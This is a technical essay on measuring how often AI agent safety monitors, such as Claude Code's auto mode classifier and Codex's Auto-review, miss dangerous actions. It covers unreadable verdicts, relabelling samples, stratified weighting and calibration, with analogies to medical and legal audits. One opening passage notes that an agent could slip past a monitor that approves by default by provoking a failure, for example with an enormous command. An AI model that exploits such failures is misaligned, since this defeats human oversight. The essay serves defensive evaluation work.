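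Approval by default also lets an agent get past the monitor if it can cause the failure, for example by writing an enormous command. *Bounded Loops* (2026) deals with a similar risk in automatic checks on agents' work. Each check can return pass, reject or "incapacity", but it may return "incapacity" only if someone called it incorrectly or a reference file it depends on is missing or unreadable. If an agent submits something empty or malformed, the check must still return pass or reject.

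A log needs a separate value for "no verdict", whatever the default. The guard described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, returns "valid = false" for both policy violations and failed parses, and marks the failed parses in an extra field. An analyst who counts only the main field will mix failed parses with violations. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a third state, "unevaluated", and leaves those actions out of the denominator. This is better than counting them as compliant or as violations, but it gives the right rate only if the unevaluated actions violate policy as often as the rest.

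### What auto mode and Auto-review do

According to their public documentation, both products withhold automatic approval when a review fails.

| Failure | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Denies the action and names the cause if it can | Doesn't run the action, and reports the timeout separately from a denial |
| Malformed output | Denies the action and suggests a retry | Blocks the action |
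| Review cannot start or finish | Depends on the cause; usually denies the action | Blocks the action |
| Conversation too long to review | Asks the user in an interactive session if it can't shorten the conversation; otherwise the action doesn't run | Blocks the action if it can't build the review prompt |

An agent may give up on a harmless plan when it is told that its action was denied, so both companies also tell it when the monitor made no judgement. According to OpenAI, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate safety filter sometimes refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then denies the action and tells the agent that the denial isn't a judgement of the action, and that it should move on to other tasks because a retry would hit the same filter.

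Older Claude Code logs are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.225, those refusals returned the same message as a genuine block and counted towards the limit at which auto mode pauses. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until the token was refreshed. Some long runs of denials in old logs may therefore have nothing to do with the agent or the classifier's judgement.

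According to Anthropic, Claude Code's list of recently denied actions leaves out any that the software denied because the classifier's response didn't parse or the safety filter refused the request. This makes the list a cleaner record of the classifier's judgements, but an incomplete record of what the agent was prevented from doing. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives "Approved", "Denied", "Aborted" and "Timed out" as examples of review statuses. None of these is specific to a parse failure, so an auditor should check the stored review transcripts before treating every "Denied" as a judgement.

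Neither company's documentation gives a rate of unreadable verdicts. Trębacz and colleagues list the signals OpenAI tracks in production, such as rejection rates, added latency and user overrides. The list doesn't include the failure rate of the reviewer's output.

### Why leaving them out biases the estimate

Suppose agents propose 240 dangerous actions, of which 180 are short commands and 60 are long scripts. If every verdict were readable, the monitor would miss 10% of the short commands and 40% of the long scripts, for a total of 42 misses and a miss rate of 17.5%. Now suppose that half of the long scripts produce unreadable output, regardless of what the verdict would have been. The 210 readable verdicts include 30 misses, a rate of 14.3%. The monitor appears to have improved because the count now includes fewer long scripts, which it misses more often.

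In this example, an analyst could correct the figure by calculating the miss rate separately for short and long actions, then weighting each rate by that group's share of all 240 actions. This works only if the long scripts with readable verdicts are typical of those with unreadable ones. If the monitor refuses exactly the scripts it would have misjudged, adjusting for length alone can't correct the estimate.

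Failures do cluster in practice. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a fixed text pattern failed to find the answer in models' replies to standard tests. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, it failed on 0.1% of replies to ARC, a set of school science questions, and on 21.2% of replies to GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3, the rates were 0% and 25%. The pattern failed more often on the harder questions for most models in the comparison, although these models were taking tests rather than judging commands as monitors.

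Before dropping unreadable verdicts, some researchers check whether they are equally common in the conditions being compared. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), under 3% of each judge's scores were unreadable, and the rate of each type of failure differed by no more than one percentage point between the original and altered inputs. This supports dropping the failures when comparing the two conditions. It is weaker support for dropping them when estimating an absolute error rate, which would still be wrong if both conditions lost the same difficult cases.

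### Bounding the miss rate

An operator that can't explain its unreadable verdicts can still calculate the best and worst cases, a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for missing data. Return to the 34 misses among 200 dangerous actions with readable verdicts, and suppose the software approved all 500 unreadable cases. If *D* of the 500 were dangerous, the miss rate is

(34 + *D*) / (200 + *D*).

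The miss rate is 17% if *D* = 0 and 534 / 700, or 76%, if *D* = 500. The upper limit is unlikely, since every unreadable case would have to be dangerous. At the usual base rate of 0.2%, only one of the 500 would be, and the miss rate would barely change. But the log alone isn't enough to rule out any value in between.

Relabelling a random 100 of the 500 narrows the range considerably. If 3 of the 100 turn out to be dangerous, the best estimate is 15 of the 500, which gives a miss rate of about 23%. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 100 runs from about 1% to 8.5%, which gives a miss rate between 19% and 31%. If none of the 100 is dangerous, the miss rate is at most about 24%. If 40 are, it is between 53% and 63%. These ranges treat the original 34 out of 200 as exact, so the full uncertainty is somewhat larger. Because a few hundred cases can change the miss rate this much, any relabelling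 sample should set aside a share for unreadable verdicts.

Relabelling can show whether an action was dangerous, but not what the monitor would have decided. If 15 of the 500 actions were dangerous, the miss rate of the monitor's own judgement could range from 15.8%, if it would have blocked them all, to 22.8%, if it would have approved them all. Running the monitor again on the stored input may not reproduce the lost verdict.

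### Calls that never reach the classifier

Tests can lose cases before the monitor judges them, too. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,551 distinct tool calls for tasks such as banking and travel booking, most of them unnecessary for the task, and measured which five defences would allow. Auto mode's classifier is available only inside Claude Code, so they couldn't send it calls directly and instead instructed the agent to propose each one. Sometimes the agent didn't, so the classifier had nothing to judge. Only 3,150 of the calls (89%) received verdicts in both of two repeat runs.

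Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls it judged, weighted by potential harm, and the missing calls could move that figure in either direction. The figure also isn't a miss rate, because an unneeded call can be harmless, such as one that checks a balance.

The same method can bound another result from Sharma and colleagues, the share of planted attacks for which a defence would have allowed every call the attacker needed. Auto mode allowed 74 of 581 attacks (12.7%), while the other defences faced 609. If auto mode had faced the remaining 28, its rate would have been between 12.2% and 16.7%. Without extra user history, none of the other four defences allowed more than 46 of 609 (7.6%), so auto mode would still have allowed the most, whatever it did on the missing attacks.

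For calls permitted by the task, the researchers rescored every defence on the smaller set that auto mode had judged. One defence, CaMeL, refused 41.5% of such calls in the full set but 32.3% in the smaller one, so comparing auto mode's result with the full-set figures would have exaggerated the difference.

### Testing the parser

An operator that keeps the monitor's raw output can run a second parser over it and check where the two parsers disagree. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) did this on a benchmark where models decide whether code is vulnerable, using three other models to reread every answer. When an answer had a verdict line, they typically agreed with it on 97% to 99.9% of samples. They agreed on only 63% to 66% for a version of gpt-oss-20b altered to stop it refusing requests, because its analysis often contradicted its verdict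 line.

About 5,200 answers had no verdict line, and the share of these called "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57% depending on the rereader. A second parser is therefore good at finding cases for a person to read, but it shouldn't silently fill in missing verdicts.

Teams should also compare failure rates by action type, input length and version, because an overall rate of 0.5% could combine 0.1% on short commands with 10% on long scripts. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* found that the rate depended heavily on the language and the prompting strategy, so a monitor that parses reliably for an English-speaking team may not for others.

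Versions matter because a new model can format its answers differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and submitted the unedited answers to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started wrapping its code in code-block marks, which the judge couldn't run. With the marks removed, the June version passed 70%, so the drop didn't reflect a loss of coding ability. A monitor update could similarly make verdicts unreadable, which would show up as a surge in blocks or approvals, depending on the software's default. A rise in the rate of unreadable verdicts therefore merits its own alarm.

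Operators can catch many of these problems before release by feeding the parser outputs with known meanings:

| Output | Correct reading |
|---|---|
| A block in the expected format | Block |
| The same block after two blank lines, or inside code-block marks | Block |
| "Unsafe", where the labels are "safe" and "unsafe" | Block |
| "Yes" to "Should this action be blocked?" | Block |
| "Yes" to "Is this action safe?" | Approve |
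| Valid JSON with no verdict in it | No verdict |
| Reasoning that stops before the verdict | No verdict |
| A refusal, or an answer containing both labels | No verdict |

These tests need no calls to the monitor's model, so an operator can run them after every change to the prompt, model or parser. They should also check whether the software then runs or stops the action, because a correctly parsed "block" verdict stops nothing if someone has left the system in observe mode.

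## Estimating error rates from a relabelled sample

A monitor's verdict can be wrong even if the log records it correctly, and teams can only find out how often this happens by relabelling actions. Few teams can relabel a whole log, so the error rate they estimate depends on which actions they choose to relabel.

Suppose a monitor reviewed 100,000 actions, approving 99,000 and blocking 1,000. A team relabels random samples of 1,500 approved actions and 300 blocked ones. It finds 3 dangerous actions in the first sample and 60 in the second.

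### Why blocks alone can't give a miss rate

A team that relabels only blocks can estimate how many were false (about 80% in this sample), but it can't estimate the miss rate, because every dangerous action it finds will be one that the monitor caught. A team short of reviewers will still be tempted to do this, because dangerous actions are easiest to find among blocks. In this sample, one block in five was dangerous, against one approval in 500.

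*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no statistical method can give a useful upper limit on missed actions from labels on blocked actions alone. Put in terms of a monitor, the proof compares two possible logs, one in which all 99,000 approved actions are safe and one in which they are all dangerous. The labels on the blocked actions are identical, so a method that uses only those labels must give the same upper limit for both logs. To be valid for both, that limit must be at least 99,000. Labelling more blocked actions or adding unlabelled data doesn't help.

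Medical researchers call a milder version of this problem verification bias. People who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, so the cases a test misses are underrepresented in the data. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan misses 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%.

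The standard correction, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, scales up each group separately. The 40 biopsied patients with normal scans stand for 400, so their 5 cancers become 50. The 50 cancers among patients with abnormal scans become about 67. The corrected miss rate is 50 / 117, or 43%. For a monitor with *N*ₐ approvals, of which the team relabels *n*ₐ and finds *d*ₐ dangerous, and the same quantities with subscript *b* for blocks, the formula is

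miss rate = (*N*ₐ × *d*ₐ/*n*ₐ) / (*N*ₐ × *d*ₐ/*n*ₐ + *N*_b × *d*_b/*n*_b).

In the running example, the approvals contain an estimated 99,000 × 3/1,500 = 198 dangerous actions, and the blocks contain an estimated 1,000 × 60/300 = 200. The estimated miss rate is therefore 198/398, or about 50%. Without scaling the sample counts to the full number of approvals and blocks, it would be 3/63, or about 5%.

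The correction assumes that, among actions with the same verdict, the chance of being relabelled doesn't depend on whether the action was dangerous. Random selection guarantees this, but relabelling the approvals that users complained about does not. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study in which 220 men tested negative on all three screening tests and had no biopsy. Only one other man with three negative results had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion. An estimate for the 220 would therefore rest on one man who was selected because he looked suspicious. The paper repeats the usual advice to examine a random share of the negatives.

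Even with random selection, the 50% estimate is very rough because it depends on only three dangerous approvals. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 1,500 runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or 41 to 578 dangerous approvals in the log. If there were exactly 200 dangerous blocks, the miss rate would be between 17% and 74%. Allowing for sampling error in the blocks raises the upper limit only to about 79%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the approvals.

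Cronin and Vickers show how much a single case can change the estimate. In their cancer example, finding one missed case instead of two among the 40 biopsies lowers the corrected miss rate from 23% to 13%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected miss rate of zero. Finding one missed case would have raised that rate to 30%.

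### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. It reported that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

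A model then regraded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are for harm of severity 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

Both percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline caught 63 with serious harm in each. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes had caused serious harm equally often. The pipeline could flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if an agent that looks for another route after a block resembles one that is misbehaving. It could also be biased in the other direction, in which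 case auto mode's real advantage would be larger.

Anthropic gave no session counts, so it is also unclear how much of the difference of 3.9 percentage points is due to chance. With 500 flagged sessions in each group, the margin of error would be 2.5 points. With 100 in each group, it would be nearly 6 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Auto mode was also still optional on those dates, and people who turned it on may have been doing different work. Anthropic says auto mode lets tasks run longer without interruption. If its sessions are longer, they have more opportunities for harm, which would make a lower rate per session more impressive.

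The comparison is some evidence that serious harm was rarer among flagged auto mode sessions, if the regrading model was equally accurate in both modes. It doesn't show that auto mode more than halves serious harm overall, or measure the classifier's miss rate. To estimate harm across all sessions, Anthropic would need to regrade a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode and combine the results with the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions.

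### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. The software leaves a large set of documents that it classifies as irrelevant, called the null set, which normally nobody reads. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents it contains. Courts sometimes require this test. In January 2023, a court ordered a company called Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents that its search queries had not matched, according to a decision published by FindLaw.

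The elusion rate is the share of actions approved by the monitor (its null set) that are dangerous. In the running example, it is 3 in 1,500, or 0.2%, even though the monitor misses about half of all dangerous actions.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. For a monitor, this means relabelling blocks. If the team had assumed that all 1,000 blocks were correct, it would have calculated a miss rate of 198 / 1,198, or 17%, instead of 50%. To estimate the miss rate of the whole system, the team would also need to sample the actions that fixed rules allowed without review.

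Large samples can also create false confidence. About 385 documents are enough to estimate a simple share to within 5 percentage points, and about 2,400 to within 2. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that the margin for recall is several times larger, because recall depends only on the relevant documents in the sample. A random sample of 2,400 actions from the running example would contain about 10 dangerous ones, so the margin around a 50% miss rate would be about 30 points.

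### Sampling risky actions more heavily

A team can find more dangerous approvals with the same number of labels if it divides the log into strata and samples the risky ones at a higher rate. It must record each action's probability of selection and weight each label by 1 divided by that probability. In the running example, the team sampled 1,500 of the 99,000 approvals and 300 of the 1,000 blocks, so each sampled approval has a weight of 66 and each sampled block has a weight of 3.33. The miss rate is the total weight of the dangerous approvals divided by the total weight of all dangerous actions in the sample. This gives the same 198 / 398 as before, and the method works with any number of strata.

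Suppose 9,000 of the approvals are for risky commands, which delete files, change permissions or send data out, and the other 90,000 are for ordinary ones. This table compares several ways to sample the approvals. The ranges are 95% gamma intervals, which epidemiologists use for weighted counts. They treat the count of 200 dangerous blocks as exact.

| Approvals relabelled | Dangerous ones found | Estimated total | Miss rate | Range |
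|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 at random | 3 | 198 | 50% | 17% to 74% |
| 500 risky, 1,000 ordinary | 10 risky, 0 ordinary | 180 | 47% | 30% to 72% |
| 1,400 risky, 100 ordinary | 28 risky, 0 ordinary | 180 | 47% | 37% to 94% |
| 3,000 at random | 6 | 198 | 50% | 27% to 68% |
| 1,500 risky, 1,500 ordinary | 30 risky, 0 ordinary | 180 | 47% | 38% to 66% |

Moving 500 labels to the risky commands narrows the range from 57 percentage points to 42 without adding any labels. Most of the improvement is at the lower end, because finding ten misses establishes that there are many. The upper end barely moves, since the 90,000 ordinary approvals could still contain hundreds of dangerous ones. Moving nearly all the labels to risky commands makes the range wider again. The 100 ordinary approvals in that sample each stand for 900 others, so many dangerous approvals could remain even though the sample contains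 none.

Under Jerzy Neyman's rule for dividing a sample, the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels within it. If 2% of risky approvals and 0.02% of ordinary ones were dangerous, the rule would split the labels almost equally between the two. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) also finds that an equal split is a better default than a proportional one when one class is rare, though for examples whose class is already known. Neyman's rule minimises variance, which isn't quite the same as lowering the upper limit. If 750 labels in each stratum turned up 15 dangerous approvals among the risky ones and none among the ordinary ones, the range would be 34% to 75%.

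In practice the team doesn't know those danger rates in advance. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman's rule generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating the standard deviations would itself take many labels. They sample each stratum in proportion to its size, but favour items within it whose scores suggest an error. On a handwritten-digit classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller on most of the other datasets they describe. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. On a second set of digits, adding strata reduced the gain from 3.4 times to 2.2 times.

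Pinterest uses a continuous version of this approach to sample content. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight that rises with its number of views and its risk score, plus a small constant so that even items with the lowest scores can be selected. Because the score affects only the chance of selection and is never used as a label, less accurate scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

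Dobi and colleagues check that the weights haven't become too uneven by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the approvals in the table, it is 1,500 when all 1,500 labels are sampled at random, about 1,190 when 500 of them are on risky commands, and only about 120 when 1,400 are. The effective sample size doesn't reflect the benefit of finding more dangerous actions, so they also track the number of violations found.

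### What happens without the weights

An analyst who forgets to apply the weights in the first sample will report a miss rate of 3 / 63, or 5%. With 500 labels on risky commands, the same mistake gives 10 / 70, or 14%, and with 1,400 it gives 28 / 88, or 32%. A team that changed its sampling plan between March and November could therefore see its reported miss rate rise from 5% to 32% while the monitor and its traffic stayed the same.

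Unweighted figures can also be too high. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend what an agent can do. Its sample deliberately overrepresented skills with bundled scripts, which made up only 11.5% of the full collection, and skills with rare types of vulnerability. In the raw sample, 38.7% of skills were vulnerable. After weighting, the estimate fell to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated detector had found in the full collection.

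Weighting can't correct for actions that had no chance of being sampled. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, and drew its validation sample only from reports an earlier stage had selected. Its weighted results apply to all the reports selected at that stage, but not to the ones rejected. The same limit applies to a two-stage monitor if the team samples only the actions the fast filter flagged.

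### When the sample contains no dangerous approvals

If a random sample of *n* approvals contains no dangerous ones, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the share of dangerous approvals at about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. It also warns that seeing no harm doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm.

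The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives, is the share of dangerous approvals at which a random sample would have only a 5% chance of containing none. If the share is *p*, a sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that a team needs 299 clean labels for a limit of 1%, and 598 for 0.5%.

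An upper limit of 0.5% on 99,000 approvals allows for as many as 495 dangerous ones. If all 1,500 sampled approvals in the running example had been safe, the limit would still have been 0.2%, or 198 dangerous approvals. With 200 dangerous actions blocked, the miss rate could then have been as high as about 50%. To show that it was below about 10%, the team would need more than 12,000 labelled approvals, all of them safe.

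If about 2,900 randomly sampled approvals all turn out to be safe, that rules out 100 or more dangerous approvals among the 99,000, with a 5% risk of error. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels for any audit, even one that chooses each action based on the labels so far. An audit with the same risk of error that almost always passes a log with no dangerous approvals would need at least about 940 labels on average here. Their result makes no assumption about where the dangerous actions are. A good marker of risk can make an estimate more precise, but it can't guarantee that the actions it marks as ordinary are safe.

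These formulas also require the monitor to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. If a team reads the misses, rewrites the monitor's prompt and tests the new version on the same sample, the result will probably be too favourable, so the team needs fresh labels for that test. Checking a growing sample repeatedly until the result looks good also makes the formulas invalid, and requires methods designed for repeated testing. The formulas also assume that the relabellers can recognise dangerous actions.

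### Actions from the same session

The intervals above treat the sampled actions as independent, but actions from one session often share a cause. An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" may issue several bad deletions in a row, and a monitor that takes the request as consent for one deletion is likely to approve the others. If all three dangerous approvals in the sample came from one such session, the team would have found one mistake rather than three.

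This matters most when a team samples whole sessions and relabels several actions from each, a design that statisticians call cluster sampling. The design effect measures the loss of precision:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*,

where *k* is the number of actions relabelled per session and *r* is the correlation between labels within a session. An *r* of 0 means that actions in a session are no more alike than actions from different sessions, and an *r* of 1 means that they all have the same label. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

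Suppose the 1,500 approvals came from 150 sessions, with 10 from each, and *r* was 0.1. The design effect would be 1.9, and the sample would be equivalent to about 790 independent approvals. The range for the miss rate would widen from 17%–74% to roughly 7%–80%. If *r* were 0.3, the sample would be equivalent to only about 405 independent approvals. The team could hardly estimate *r* from three dangerous approvals, so it should try several values.

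Cluster sampling can still be worthwhile because a reviewer has to read the conversation before judging any action in it. If reading takes 9 minutes and each judgement takes 1 minute, reviewing 1,500 approvals from separate sessions takes 15,000 minutes, while reviewing 10 from each of 150 sessions takes 2,850. At an *r* of 0.1, the clustered sample provides about half the information in a fifth of the time.

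Sampling individual actions at random avoids most of the clustering problem if the aim is only to describe the log. A team that wants to predict next month's miss rate still has to allow for it, because next month will bring different sessions. If one unusual session supplied half the dangerous approvals in the log, even labelling every action would leave that prediction uncertain. A common solution is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole sessions at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the miss rate each time. The spread of the results reflects differences between sessions. If one automated job starts hundreds of similar sessions, the team should treat the job as the cluster.

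### Combining a cheap score with a few labels

A second model could score every approved action for danger at low cost. Its average score would be a biased estimate of the share of dangerous approvals, but a labelled sample can correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

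estimate = λ × (average score of the unlabelled actions) + average of (label − λ × score) over the labelled actions.

Labels are 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe. Suppose λ is 1, the scores average 0.5% over the unlabelled approvals and 0.6% over the labelled ones, and 0.2% of the labelled ones are dangerous. The estimate is 0.5% + (0.2% − 0.6%) = 0.1%. The higher average score of the labelled approvals suggests that they happened to be riskier than the unlabelled ones, so the method lowers the estimate from 0.2%. The scores may be far too high overall, but this error cancels out because the method uses only the difference between the two averages. To get a miss rate, the team multiplies the result by the number of approvals and combines it with the estimate for blocks.

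The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, but poor scores can make it less precise. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the original method, in which λ is 1, worse than using the labels alone. It therefore chooses λ from the data. A λ of 0 ignores the scores completely, so with a suitable choice the variance need not be higher than with labels alone. If there are many more unlabelled actions than labelled ones, the best λ reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between scores and labels. For a yes-or-no flag on rare events, this is roughly

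(share of flagged actions that are dangerous) × (share of dangerous actions that are flagged).

A cheap model might flag 9,000 of the 99,000 approvals, including 180 of the 198 dangerous ones. It would find 91% of them, but only 2% of its flags would be correct, so even the best λ would reduce the variance by less than 2%. With a λ of 1, the false flags would make the variance about 40 times as high as with labels alone. The same model would be much more useful for choosing what to label. Splitting the approvals into flagged and unflagged strata and labelling 750 from each would reduce the variance by about two-thirds.

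If a much more selective model flagged only 250 approvals and 150 of them were dangerous, the best λ would reduce the variance by about 45%. But the team could also label all 250 and then sample the rest of the log. When dangerous approvals are this rare, it usually makes sense to use a score for sampling first, then check whether prediction-powered inference reduces the variance further within each stratum.

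The labels must also come from the log the team is studying. Lee and colleagues show that the version with a λ of 1 becomes biased if the share of dangerous cases in the labelled set differs from the share in the traffic. If the team samples some strata more heavily, it has to apply the formula within each stratum or include the sampling weights.

Estimates by stratum can also reveal faults that an overall average hides. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested prediction-powered monitoring with a cheap AI judge scoring every item and a stronger one scoring a sample. In one experiment, quality fell slightly on a single topic in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect. Separate tests for each topic detected the fall, but a pooled test never did, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. A pooled test could also miss that a monitor had become worse only at judging database commands.

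### Calibration curves for monitors that give scores

If a monitor gives each action a risk score, the same relabelled sample can show whether the scores match reality. The team divides the sampled actions into bands by score. With *w* for an action's sampling weight, *s* for its score and *y* for its label, it calculates for each band

average score = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*, and share dangerous = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*.

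Plotting the share dangerous against the average score gives the calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated monitor, all the points would lie on the diagonal. Suppose the monitor in the running example blocks every action with a score of 10% or more, and that the team draws a new sample by score:

| Score | Actions | Relabelled | Dangerous found | Average score | Share dangerous | 95% interval |
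|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 95,000 | 950 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 1% to 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% to 4.5% |
| 10% to 50% | 800 | 200 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| Above 50% | 200 | 200 | 120 | 75% | 60% | All relabelled |

The monitor overstates the risk of the actions it blocks, and this part of the curve is fairly reliable. Among actions that scored below 1%, the match between the scores and the actual share of dangerous actions depends on one dangerous action. Without it the share would be zero, and one more would double it. *Counting the Uncounted* similarly warns that a single chance observation can change a yearly rate severalfold when the rate is based on a handful of positive cases.

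The lowest band also contains about half of the estimated misses. Its interval runs from 3 to about 560 dangerous approvals (0.003% to 0.6%), but both ends look like zero on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale makes the difference visible, though a band where relabelling found no dangerous approvals can then be shown only as an upper limit. Merging bands would smooth the curve but could hide errors that cancel out.

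Checking calibration takes far fewer labels in the middle of a monitor's scale than at the bottom, where a sample of fifty would probably contain no dangerous actions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reviewed 50 skills with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, of which about half should be vulnerable if the detector is calibrated. Of these, 22 were vulnerable, 19 were not, and expert annotators disagreed about the other 9. The share of vulnerable skills was therefore between 44% and 62%, depending on the disputed cases, which is close to the expected half.

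In the table above, every action in a band had the same chance of selection, so the weights cancel out. They matter when the chance also depends on something else, such as the type of command. Suppose the 4,000 actions that scored 1% to 10% include 400 deletions. The team relabels 200 of the deletions and finds 20 dangerous, then relabels 180 of the other 3,600 actions and finds 3. The weighted share of dangerous actions is (20 × 2 + 3 × 20) / 4,000 = 2.5%, which matches the average score. Without the weights, the share would be 23 / 380, or 6%, and the team might wrongly conclude that the monitor's scores are too low and lower the blocking threshold.

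## How medical coding audits sample and score decisions

Health auditors have been relabelling samples of routine decisions for decades. After a patient's visit or hospital stay, staff or software read the record and assign standard codes for the illness and treatment. In many health systems, those codes determine what the hospital or doctor earns. An auditor later recodes a sample of records from the same notes and compares the results. The original code corresponds to a monitor's verdict, and the auditor's code to the reference label.

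### Medicare's yearly sample

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS uses its Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) programme to estimate how much Medicare pays wrongly when it pays providers' bills directly. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress, lists CERT separately from the contractors that investigate suspicious claims or run targeted audits to recover money. Those contractors pick claims that look wrong, so their findings can't show how often Medicare pays wrongly overall.

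According to CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program*, CERT works as follows:

1. CMS draws a stratified random sample from a year's claims, including claims that its payment contractors denied.
2. It requests the medical records from the provider that sent the bill and, where necessary, from whoever ordered the service.
3. If no records arrive within 75 days, the claim counts as an error. The limit falls to 60 days from the 2026 report. Reviewers still read late records that arrive before the year's final deadline.
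4. Nurses, doctors and certified coders check the claim against the records and Medicare's rules, and assign any error to one of five categories.
5. The contractors recover overpayments and repay underpayments. Providers can appeal, and the published rate reflects the final decisions.

Appeals probably lower the rate slightly, because providers have good reason to contest findings that cost them money but little reason to point out overpayments that reviewers missed.

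The latest improper payment rate for Medicare fee-for-service is 6.55%, or $28.83 billion, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%. According to CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), the sample contained 49,061 claims, of which 37,651 counted towards the rate. More than half of the sampled hospital inpatient claims did not count, for reasons such as the contractor returning the claim to the hospital or settling it too late. An operator auditing a monitor should also publish both counts, so that readers can see how much of the sample is missing.

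CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* bases its 2025 rate on claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so even the newest claims were about 18 months old when CMS issued its fact sheet in January 2026. Auto mode's default classifier changed within eight months of launch, so an audit on CERT's timetable would describe a monitor that its operator had already replaced.

To get the rate, CMS weights the sampled claims by stratum and then calculates

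rate = Σ *Tᵢ* × (*eᵢ* / *pᵢ*) / Σ *Tᵢ*,

where *eᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the improper payments and total payments projected from the sample for one contractor's group of claims, and *Tᵢ* is the amount known to have been paid on that group. If the sample happens to include unusually expensive claims, *eᵢ* and *pᵢ* both tend to rise, so their ratio changes less than either would alone.

This formula counts dollars rather than decisions, so its result can differ greatly from the share of bills with errors. Reviewers found errors in 11.3% of the sampled bills for one common office visit, but CMS estimates that only 5.0% of the money was improper. When a bill should have carried a cheaper code, only the difference in price counts as improper. An operator could similarly weight each of a monitor's misses by the harm it caused, but should also publish the unweighted count, because harm scores are opinions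 rather than recorded facts like prices.

A sample that is large enough for one national figure may be far too small for its parts. The health department's inspector general produced the estimate from 1996 to 2002 with about 6,000 claims a year, which CMS says was too few for rates by contractor or type of service. The current sample is about six times as large and still gives very uneven results by state:

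| State | Claims reviewed | Improper payment rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4,542 | 7.8% | 6.4% to 9.1% |
| Massachusetts | 1,090 | 4.4% | 3.0% to 5.8% |
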